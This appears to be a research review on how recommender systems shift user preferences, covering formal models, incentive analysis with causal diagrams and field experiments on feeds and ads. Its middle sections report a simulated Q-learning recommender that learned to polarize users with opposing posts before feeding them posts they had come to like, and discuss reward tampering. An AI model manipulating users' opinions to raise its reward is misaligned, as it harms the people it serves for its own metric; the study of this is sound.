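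For an item that the system keeps showing, weak degeneracy requires only that interest above some level always has some chance of rising further, and interest below that level some chance of falling further. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest is bounded and that, on average, very high interest rises and very low interest falls by at least some fixed amount.

Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Her interest in an item rose by δ if she clicked on it and fell by δ if she didn't. Each item had its own δ, between −0.01 and 0.01. Her interests changed fastest with a recommender that knew every δ and always picked the items with the highest values. The next fastest was a recommender that knew her current interests and showed her favourites, followed by two standard algorithms that learn by trial and error. Random recommendations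 changed her interests most slowly, but they still changed them, which is a problem for anyone using them as a neutral baseline.

They state that interest in every item runs off to an extreme in this simulation, but under their own rule this holds only when δ is positive. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest, so high interest tends to fall back. Such an item is still weakly degenerate, because a long enough run of luck will eventually carry interest past any level, but with steps this small that would take an enormously long time. Tastes can therefore meet the conditions for weak degeneracy and still stay about the same for a lifetime.

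The best remedies in the paper were continuous random exploration and a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item needs to appear repeatedly. A growing catalogue slowed the change but did not stop it for the two recommenders that knew the user's interests or the δs. Adding a little noise to the recommender that showed the user's favourites sped up the change, because the noise helped it find items that reinforced themselves faster.

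Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that Jiang's model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders infer a response to one item from responses to similar ones. Working at Harvard and Facebook, they studied a recommender that gives each item a score s = u·x and predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s), where σ is a function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Here u is the system's estimate of her preferences. The drift assumption is that her true probability of liking the item is a little more extreme than the prediction:

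true probability = σ(s) + γ α r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 s e^(−s²)

The factor γ is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1, and α keeps the result a valid probability. The drift is strongest for mild opinions, at a score of about 0.7, and fades for firm ones. At that score, with γ = 0.5, the system predicts a 67% chance that a user will like the item, but the true probability is 83%. When the system raises its estimate to match, her true probability is then above the new estimate too.

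Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the catalogue varies along every feature, the loop leaves u unchanged only at u = 0, where the system has no information about what the user likes. From any other start, u grows longer at every step. If the features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero. They leave open how fast this happens. The result follows quite directly from the assumption that a user's reactions always exceed the prediction.

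In simulations, users who started with some interest in a rare type of problematic content saw more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Ordinary items that resembled it led users toward it. Removing most of the problematic items did not stop the rise, but making the system update its estimates more slowly reduced it.

Facebook tested a related remedy on users who had seen borderline nudity in more than 25% of their videos in a week. For three weeks, it multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and changed nothing for a control group of the same size. The treated users saw less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that they had been getting more of it than they wanted. The test did not measure whether the recommender had caused their taste for this content or whether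 the treatment reduced that taste.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, let people's tastes move away from content as well as towards it. They keep the preference vector p at length 1, so that only its direction matters. After the user sees item q, p becomes

p + η (p·q) q

rescaled to length 1, where η is her susceptibility. She moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes, by an amount proportional to the strength of her reaction. If the system shows the same item every time, then after t showings

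1/(pₜ·q)² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × [1/(p₀·q)² − 1]

With η = 0.1, a user's liking for an item, on a scale from −1 to 1, rises from 0.1 to 0.74 after 25 showings and to over 0.99 after 50. In this model, the recommender can therefore please a user just by finding an item the user doesn't dislike and showing it repeatedly. If there are fewer items than users and the recommender keeps showing each user the item nearest to their tastes, users with varied tastes converge on the same few items, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

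One proposed alternative goal is to keep a user's preferences where they started. Always showing the item closest to her taste fails, because her taste still shifts until it matches that item. Showing a random mix of items can work if their average pull is towards her original taste. For example, a listener whose taste lies midway between folk and country could get an even mix of both, as long as the two styles are similar enough that fans of one tend to like the other. The guarantee that this works requires a varied catalogue, knowledge of the user's starting taste, and a user who becomes less susceptible to influence over time.

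### Models with other reactions

Dean and Morgenstern took their update rule from research on biased assimilation, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that confirms one's views. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that biased assimilation promotes polarization, particularly when people are mostly connected to others like themselves. Recent models that change either how users react to recommendations or what surrounds the users produce different results.

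*On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) models influence with a bell-shaped curve, so a recommendation's effect depends on how far it lies from a person's prior belief and on how sensitive she is. When everyone receives the same recommendation, the population can settle in either of two stable states, so a small initial difference can have a large unintended effect. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) reports repeated simulations in which many of the stances content could take were ineffective in changing opinions, and some initial distributions of opinion polarized more easily than others. These results are evidence against treating runaway drift as the normal outcome.

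In other models, the user partly resists the system's influence. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), she can decline to consume what the system recommends. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) gives each person an inherent profile as well as an attraction to what she has consumed. An inherent profile can make a large difference. If the user in the two-topic example also moved 2% of the way back to her original 0.50 at each step, her chance of clicking would level off at 0.67 instead of approaching certainty.

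Variety is the usual remedy, but how well it works differs between models. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), occasionally recommending content that differs from a user's opinion prevents a steady drift to the extremes but reduces engagement somewhat. The paper illustrates this with a simulation of 100 people over 30 time steps. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) adds friends who influence one another and creators who adapt to their audience. It cites earlier work in which standard ways of promoting diversity were not enough, but finds that balancing diversity and personalization counteracts opinion clustering.

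None of these models can show how real users react, because each one assumes the reaction. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that researchers can borrow such assumptions from existing literature or learn them from data. Carroll and colleagues learned them from data, but tested their method only on simulated users.

### Whether there are preferences to shift

All of these definitions assume that a user has preferences before she chooses. Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, argue that people often construct preferences in the moment, under the influence of passing circumstances. For example, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, describe experiments in which thinking about the digits of their social security number led people to set very different prices for a bottle of wine. Ariely and Norton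 argue that people then mistake the effect of such circumstances for a stable taste. They observe what they did before, infer that they must have liked it, and do it again, which Ariely and Norton call self-herding.

If this is right, Ruth may have had no view about council clips until she watched one. Carroll and colleagues cite Ariely and Norton and acknowledge this as a limitation of their method.

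*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people picked their favourite jam, the experimenters secretly switched it, and the participants then justified a choice they had not made. This shows that people can be wrong about their reasons, but the participants may still have preferred the jam they first picked.

A more direct test has people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain an objection by Chen and Risen that undermines many of these studies. The first ratings are imprecise, and the choice reveals which item the person already liked better, so the second ratings would tend to move apart even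 if the person's preferences had not changed. Click logs have the same problem, since a click can reflect a taste the user already had as well as help create one.

If Ariely and Norton are still right, it is doubtful that users have an original taste that a recommender should leave alone or restore. Part of the chess case also becomes doubtful, because there may be no fact about whether the user would always have liked chess or came to like it by watching.

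An app could randomly assign people to two recommenders for a month and then show everyone the same slate. If the two groups choose differently, the recommenders caused the difference, whether people already had their preferences or formed them on the spot. *Constructive Alignment* allows for this by comparing the distributions of people's actions in a fixed setting when their preferences can't be observed. The result would describe only how people choose in that setting, so researchers would need to test several settings, after a delay, to show that the difference was more than a passing effect of the screen. The comparison also wouldn't show whether habit, belief or liking was responsible.

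A recommender would also have more influence if people construct their preferences, because the slates it picks determine which past choices they can look back on when they work out what they like.

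## User tampering, in which changing the user pays

In user tampering, a recommender changes a user's preferences or opinions to get more engagement later. A recommender that always shows the item a user is most likely to click next can also change the user's tastes, but it isn't designed to gain from the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans formally defined user tampering, a concern Russell had raised, and then trained a small recommender that polarized simulated users before showing them the posts they had come to like.

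### Finding incentives in a diagram

Their definition uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions, the variables around it and its reward affect one another. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one variable may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so a variable that changes over time, such as Ruth's opinions, appears once for each time step.

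*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which variables an agent has reason to influence. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the agent's reward depends on how its decision affects that variable. The test is to keep the agent's decision fixed, give this one variable the value it would have had after a different decision, and see whether the expected reward changes.

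Suppose Ruth's app can show her either a council clip or a bread lesson tonight, and will show her a council clip tomorrow whichever it picks. She has a 30% chance of clicking on the clip tonight and a 50% chance of clicking on the lesson. Her chance of clicking tomorrow is 60% if she sees the clip tonight and 30% if she sees the lesson. Over the two days, the clip brings 0.9 expected clicks and the lesson 0.8, so an app that counts clicks on both days shows the clip. If Ruth saw the clip tonight but ended up with the opinions that the lesson would have left her with, the expected clicks would fall to 0.6. The app therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

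The incentive can exist even when the best policy does not change her opinions. If the clip raised the chance of a click tomorrow only to 40%, it would bring 0.7 clicks in total, and the app would show the lesson, which would bring 0.8. The incentive would still exist by the definition, because the lesson tonight combined with the opinions produced by the clip would bring 0.9, even though the app has no way to get both.

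Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a reward. Ruth's opinions before she opened the app are not on such a path, because the app cannot affect them. Side effects are excluded too. If a system is rewarded only for the next click, changing what she wants next week does not affect its reward.

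An arrow in the diagram means that one variable may influence another, but that influence could be zero. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and conclusions drawn from it may be wrong if the analyst drew the wrong arrows.

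### The path through the user's opinions

In the simplest diagram of a recommender, the state is a record of recent recommendations and clicks. Each recommendation affects the next state, and the reward depends on whether that state contains a new click. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this record omits important interests and opinions of the user, so they add a hidden variable, θ, to represent them. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have identical click histories but different reasons for clicking, so the same recommendation would affect them differently.

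The user's opinions affect whether she clicks, so an arrow runs from θ to the next state. What she reads may change her opinions, so another arrow runs from each recommendation to the next value of θ. Together they create the path that Kasirzadeh and Evans object to:

recommendation → later opinion → later click → reward

A path that runs only through the record of clicks is harmless in their view, since the designers want the system to get clicks by recommending things people like. The path through θ gives the system another way to get clicks. This path is hard to remove by changing what the system records, because a recommender with no record of clicks could not learn which recommendations work.

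### When tampering is learnable, and when a system exploits it

Kasirzadeh and Evans define when user tampering is learnable and when a recommender exploits it. User tampering is learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's opinions, meaning that it can change them and that some change would raise its expected reward. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its learned policy makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations do not affect later preferences.

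Even when tampering is learnable, a system may never do it. The learner may settle on a good policy that doesn't change users' opinions, or have too little data to detect that early recommendations affect later clicks. Krueger and colleagues made a similar distinction between revealing an incentive and pursuing it.

However, the definition of exploitation also covers policies that protect the user's preferences. Suppose engineers penalize Ruth's app for changing her tastes, and it therefore shows her fewer council clips. If clips could not affect her tastes, the penalty would never apply and the app would show more of them. Its policy differs between the two cases, so it counts as exploiting user tampering.

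Even a myopic recommender can meet the definition. If watching council clips makes people like them more, the system will learn from its log that people who have watched twenty are likely to click on another, and it will recommend one. If tastes were fixed, the same viewing history might predict fewer clicks and lead to a different recommendation. The system is responding to a change in taste, but it doesn't choose recommendations in order to cause one. Because a difference in one state is enough, the definition can also be met by chance differences between training runs in states that almost never arise.

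A test that looks at why the system chose its action avoids most of this. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because guaranteeing its destruction would not change his choice.

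Suppose a recommender shows right-wing posts to a left-wing user who rarely clicks on them. The system intends to change her opinions, because it would have no reason to show her these posts if left-wing posts changed her opinions in the same way. The app that avoids a penalty intends to leave Ruth's tastes as they are, and the myopic recommender intends neither to change nor preserve them.

Ward and colleagues prove that the path condition for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive. To apply their test, a researcher needs to know the agent's own model of the world or see how its behaviour adapts when the environment changes, so a log of past recommendations would not be enough.

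### Changing the user and changing the reward

Reward tampering occurs when an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues thought recommenders might already do this. By their account, social media algorithms are tampering with their reward if they are meant to serve useful content but influence users' emotions to get more likes, as Russell suggested they do.

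The main example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the software starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the error. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward settings directly. An agent that maximizes the reward it observes sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and pushes both into the goal area.

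Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is different. If a recommender's reward function gives one point per click, it still does so after the user's opinions have changed. The change is in the transition function, the rule for what happens after each recommendation, so they call this transition tampering. The user's opinions also have no fixed, correct value that the system could recover, because its recommendations influence them.

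Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that whether something counts as reward tampering depends on which part of the environment one treats as the reward function. If the designers use clicks as a user's verdict on what is useful, changing the user is a good deal like changing the judge. The choice of label matters less than whether the same remedies work, and most of them don't carry over:

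| Remedy for reward tampering | What the agent does | Requires that the hidden parameters do not affect later states |
|---|---|---|
| Time-inconsistency-considering | Judges plans by its present reward function and allows for later changes in its own goals | Yes |
| Direct learning | Treats what the user provides as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function | Yes |
| Counterfactual | Optimizes the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Yes |
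| Time-inconsistency-ignoring | Judges plans by its present reward function and plans as if that function will never change | No |

In a recommender, the hidden parameters are the user's opinions, which affect later states through her clicks. This rules out the remedies in the top three rows. The last remedy could work if the system stored a model of the user's tastes and received reward for the clicks the model predicted instead of her real ones. *Agent Incentives* also proposes this design. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that nobody yet knows how to update such a model when a user becomes interested in politics on her own.

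Storing a model of the user's opinions also solves a problem that they do not mention. The last remedy still assumes that the parameters affect the world only through the agent's actions. This is true of a stored model, but the user's real opinions also affect the world directly whenever she clicks.

### Thirty recommendations to a simulated user

To find out whether a learner would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a service that recommends 30 political posts to a user, one at a time. Each post comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The five types of user start with these chances of clicking:

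| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that is above 1 on average. Similarly, seeing left-wing posts raises right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing posts, on average, while centrists do not react. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the chances at 0.75 so that nobody would click on everything from one side, although a formula in their appendix puts the cap at 1.

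The recommender receives one point per click, with a discount factor of 0.999. It has no access to the click probabilities. Its state is six counts, which record how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user has clicked. There are about 1.9 million possible states.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning with a table of values instead of a neural network. They chose this method because it provably converges to the best policy, while a deep network might have settled on a safe policy even if tampering earned more. But the proof assumes that the state includes everything relevant to the next step. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, notes that recommenders do not satisfy this assumption, because they have data on people's clicks but not on their tastes. The six counts also omit the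 order of the posts. In practice, though, repeated training runs produced the same strategy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained policy 10,000 times with each type of user. With left-wing users it had three overlapping phases:

1. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked but which made them more likely to click on left-wing ones.
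3. In the second half, it mainly showed left-wing posts.

It did the reverse with right-wing users, so it had not learned to push everyone in one direction. It showed centrists what they already liked.

The policy also used this strategy on four types of user that were not in the training set: an extreme left-wing user, an extreme right-wing user, and an "anti-centrist" on each side. Their initial tastes differed from those of the training users, but they reacted to opposing posts by the same rule, so the result does not show how the policy would do with people who react differently.

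An example shows how the strategy increases clicks. Suppose the system has identified a strong left user, and each right-wing post she sees multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by exactly 1.1. Showing her 30 left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. Showing her seven right-wing posts first would raise that chance from 0.40 to the cap of 0.75, and the remaining 23 left-wing posts would then bring the total to about 18.

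Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation calls for a comparison with a second recommender, trained on users whose preferences never change. They did not run that comparison, but their conclusion is still convincing. If preferences were fixed, a system that had already identified a user as left-wing would gain nothing by spending a quarter of the session on the posts she was least likely to click.

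### What the baseline shows

They compared the learned policy with random recommendations and with a simple baseline, which recommends at random for the first ten posts and then always uses the source with the highest average reward so far. The baseline earned about as much reward as the learned policy.

This shows that a system in this environment can do well without deliberately polarizing anyone, so the designers would lose little by forbidding the strategy. The learner adopted it anyway, because a maximizer chooses the higher-scoring policy even when the advantage is small. Ward and colleagues give a more extreme case, adapted from Kasirzadeh and Evans. A recommender can either match a user's preference for comedy or drama, or show addictive videos that everyone watches. Both policies get the user to watch every time, so the reward doesn't favor the helpful one.

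The baseline also polarizes users, so its result does not show that leaving them alone earns as much as polarizing them. On average, three or four of its ten random posts come from the opposing source. In the example with a factor of 1.1, these would raise a strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.40 to about 0.55. A policy that never shows a user opposing posts once it knows which side she is on would be a better comparison.

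### Later simulations

Kasirzadeh and Evans called for tests with deep Q-learning, longer sessions, and simulated users who react more like real people. Later studies have covered parts of this. Sparr built a simulation with a continuous scale of political belief, but designed the agents' rewards to make them manipulate users. For example, one agent was rewarded for polarizing people and another for depolarizing them. The study therefore addresses what an operator could do on purpose, not whether manipulation emerges from a reward for clicks.

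*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) compares a recommender that has no model of its users with an idealized one that predicts how opinions will develop and plans accordingly. In simulations, both raised engagement effectively and could influence opinions. The designers give the idealized recommender its model of opinion change, so its success doesn't show whether a system could learn such a model from clicks. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) find that a recommender that plans over an unlimited horizon can destabilize people's opinions if its objective gives too much weight to engagement.

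Other researchers have used language models to simulate users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives its simulated users a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect, so they are much more detailed than users defined by three click probabilities. But it measures how varied and concentrated the recommendations are, which doesn't establish whether preferences changed, because a recommender can narrow what it shows without changing what users want.

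*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) models changes in opinion, but its simulated users have no memory of earlier posts and it leaves out repeated exposure, so it cannot test a strategy that polarizes people first and profits later. It also leaves open how realistic such users are.

### The argument, premise by premise

The simulation is one instance of Russell's argument. The argument has four conditions, treated here as premises: content changes preferences, some preferences bring more engagement than others, the horizon is long enough for the learner to benefit from changing them, and the learner can find the strategy of doing so.

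The simulation is not evidence that content changes preferences, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built that change into it. They based it on a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. That study was about people's political views, whereas the simulation depends on a change in what users click on. A person could become more left-wing without wanting to read more left-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans obscure the difference by using "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably.

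A defender can fairly reply that the general argument does not depend on this particular reaction. If opposing posts made people more moderate, the three-phase strategy would fail, but another sequence of posts might work. But that means the evidence for this premise has to come from real users.

The premise that some preferences bring more engagement seems easier to accept, because people clearly differ in how much they use an app. But the simulation makes it true through the convenient assumptions that polarization raises one of a user's click chances and lowers none, and that nobody leaves the service, however many unwelcome posts they see. Outside the simulation, if Ruth has an hour a day for videos, a new interest in politics may just replace some of her baking videos. A week of posts she dislikes might make her delete the app.

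Sparr gives an example in which the premise would hold. Fans of Band C listen to the most music on a service and fans of Band A to the least, and people who come to like Band B also come to like Band C. A recommender could increase total listening by playing Band B to Band A's fans until they were ready for Band C. This works only if liking Band C causes people to listen more. If heavy listeners just tend to discover Band C, getting a light listener to like it would not increase listening, and comparing Band A's fans with Band C's could not show which explanation is right.

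The strategy needs a shorter horizon when each recommendation affects the user more strongly. Showing one right-wing post to the strong left user loses 0.3 expected clicks. If this multiplies her later click chance by 1.1, each later left-wing post gains 0.04 expected clicks, and the system is ahead after eight of them. If the factor is 1.01, it takes more than 75 posts, so this kind of tampering would not increase total clicks within a session of 30 posts. In an endless session, tampering would increase discounted clicks only if the discount factor were above 0.88 in the stronger case and above 0.98 in the weaker one.

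Many recommenders predict only an immediate response. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that this may not protect users from tampering if the system picks each item by its predicted effect on a long-term measure. For example, an app might predict how many hours Ruth will watch over the next month if it shows her a given video now, and then show the video with the highest prediction. The app does no planning, but it learns to predict from logs of how people behaved under its previous version. When it retrains on logs from the new version, its predictions include the benefit of the better choices that this version makes later in the month.

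Repeating these steps amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that approaches the best long-term policy. The effective horizon of such an app is then about as long as that of the longest-term measure it predicts. The argument simplifies how companies retrain their systems, but it means that a recommender is not necessarily myopic just because it doesn't use reinforcement learning.

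Of the premises, the simulation best supports the last, that the learner can find the strategy. The simulated recommender had no concept of opinion and no information beyond its six counts, yet it learned to identify users, polarize them and then satisfy them. But its task was easy, with three possible actions, five types of user, and an effect that appeared within 30 steps.

Learning is harder on real platforms because tastes change slowly and noisily. Sparr also points out that the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. A platform can partly offset the noise by pooling data from millions of users, since an effect too small to detect in one person may be clear in the average.

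To learn the three-phase strategy, a system would also need data with many cases in which users saw a run of posts they disliked and then a run of posts they liked. The simulated recommender could generate these cases itself because it was free to try anything. Companies, however, usually train on logs of past recommendations, because experimenting on real users means showing them some bad recommendations. Those logs would contain few such cases if the recommender that produced them already matched people's tastes well.

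## What experiments on real users show

Simulated users change their tastes because a programmer wrote a rule that makes them. Experiments on real people can test whether feeds have such effects outside a simulation, but public debate often runs together three separate claims:

- Feeds change the people who use them.
- Feeds ranked by engagement change people more than other feeds do.
- A deployed recommender has learned to change its users because this increases engagement.

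Researchers can test whether feeds change people by randomly assigning users to different feeds and later comparing what they think or choose. To test whether ranking by engagement causes the difference, they have to compare a feed ranked by engagement with one ranked another way. Neither comparison shows why a recommender chose its items. A myopic system can change tastes as a side effect, so evidence of learned manipulation would have to show that the system would have chosen differently if changing users had not increased its reward.

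### How Google measured what ads teach people

Google's engineers solved much of the measurement problem while studying search ads. People who keep seeing poor ads may stop clicking on them (ads blindness), and good ads can make people more likely to click (ads sightedness). *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the engineers separated this learned change from the immediate effect of showing different ads.

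Suppose Google wants to know what happens if it shows more ads. Version A is the current page and version B has extra ads. With invented numbers, the experiment runs as follows:

1. In the pre-period, both groups see version A. Each makes 10 ad clicks per 100 searches, which confirms that random assignment produced similar groups.
2. In the treatment period, one group sees version B for about three months while the other stays on A. The B group now makes 12 clicks per 100 searches and the A group still makes 10.
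3. In the post-period, both groups see version A again. The group that used to see B makes 9.5 clicks and the other group 10.

Both groups see the same page in the post-period, so the 5% gap must come from what they saw before. People had already become less willing to click during the treatment period, but the extra ads hid this change.

The engineers could not measure the learned change directly during the treatment period, because it is often much smaller than the immediate effect, which varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine. They found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model.

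A post-period gives no result until the treatment ends, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a second experiment that also served version B. Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Each day it drew a new random sample of cookies from a large pool that normally saw version A, and showed them version B for that day only.

On day 60, the long-term group and the newly drawn group both see version B, but only the long-term group has used it for two months. If the new group makes 12.6 clicks per 100 searches and the long-term group makes 12, the learned change is again about 5%. The engineers can repeat this comparison every day to track how the change develops.

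They followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click approached a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curves were roughly of the form

learned change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

with the same rate k for all ten.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the change depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, meaning the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the paper says was good for both users and the business.

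This is strong evidence that what a system shows people changes how they later respond to the same page. A similar gap could in principle appear if some users' cookies were more likely than others' to survive for months, but it is hard to see why that bias would vary with the quality of the ads. The engineers also ran negative controls and found that the effects varied sensibly with the size of the treatment.

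It is weaker evidence that people's wants changed. Someone who has clicked on five misleading ads may expect the sixth to mislead her too, but still want the same products. The measurements also describe groups, not individual users.

A video app could use the same design by recommending different videos to two groups for a few months and then the same videos to both. The experiments on political feeds rarely include this second period.

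In a 2013 laboratory study that asked people directly how much they liked things, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported that people's ratings moved towards the rating a recommender had shown them. People may have changed how they reported their enjoyment rather than how much they enjoyed things, and a rating given on the spot doesn't show what someone would choose a month later. The effect is still a problem for a recommender that trains on ratings, because its predictions would influence the ratings and so seem more accurate than they were.

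### Changing which political posts people see

The most direct evidence that a social media feed changes people comes from *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). *Science* published a revised version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarization is hostility towards people who support the other party, not disagreement about policy.

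The experiment took place on X in the summer of 2024, before the US election. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

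The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added hostile posts to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study. The first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its controls. For the second group, the extension added one hostile post, taken from another participant's feed, for roughly every 30 posts in a long scrolling session, and this group saw 23% more hostile posts than its controls.

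Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, barely exclude zero. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results of +3.2 and −2.6 degrees.

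Anger and sadness also fell or rose by about four to five points out of 100 while people were reading. These effects were gone by the final survey, which people answered the day after the treatment ended, though that survey used a different question, about feelings over the past week. The change in warmth lasted at least until the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues compare its size to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, but the experiment did not follow people long enough to show whether the change would last longer.

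People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and liked 5.46%, compared with 4.48%. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the change in time spent on X. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than other political posts. The study shows that a feed can change people's feelings about their opponents, but it does not show that doing so increases engagement.

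The experiment also can't show whether ranking by engagement makes a feed more polarizing, because the control groups saw X's ordinary ranked feed and the treated groups saw a version of it that the researchers had changed.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested recommendations on 8,883 people and found much less change. They built a website that looked like YouTube. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each following video from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched, while for the others, two agreed and two disagreed. Participants watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes.

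Among conservatives, the share of chosen videos that were liberal was 12 percentage points lower with one-sided recommendations than with balanced ones. Among liberals, it was 6 points higher. People choosing at random would also have shown a difference of about 12 points, because the one-sided and balanced recommendations offered different videos. As with Ruth's slates, the recommendations changed what people clicked, but there was no sign that they changed people's preferences.

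The effects on political attitudes were mostly too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which one-sided recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The smallest effects the experiments could reliably detect were between 0.02 and 0.04.

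They also detected an effect of the first video on moderates, which suggests that insensitive measurements did not cause the null results. A typical persuasion experiment also shows people much less material. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable studies in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds.

The fourth experiment tested the effect of a rabbit hole, in which each recommendation is more extreme than the last. Participants watched fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and both kinds of sequence had the same effect on their views. Liu and colleagues also analysed YouTube's actual recommendations and found that, after extreme videos, it recommended slightly more moderate ones.

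These results are evidence against the claim that one-sided recommendations quickly radicalize large numbers of people. They don't test YouTube's personalized recommender, because Liu and colleagues used recommendations that did not depend on a viewer's history, limited them to one topic and then changed the mix. Liu and colleagues also cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues, in which nudges led more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news, again with no detectable effect on their attitudes.

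### Ranked feeds compared with chronological ones

Researchers can test whether a platform's ranking algorithm changes people by switching some users to a chronological feed. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For three months, randomly chosen volunteers saw the newest posts first instead of the default ranked feed.

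People who lost the ranked feed spent much less time on the platforms. Guess and colleagues report that these users also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and level of polarization did not detectably change.

Other experiments in the same collaboration between Meta and academic researchers showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, or fewer reshared posts. These changes did not affect people's attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the studies show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarization.

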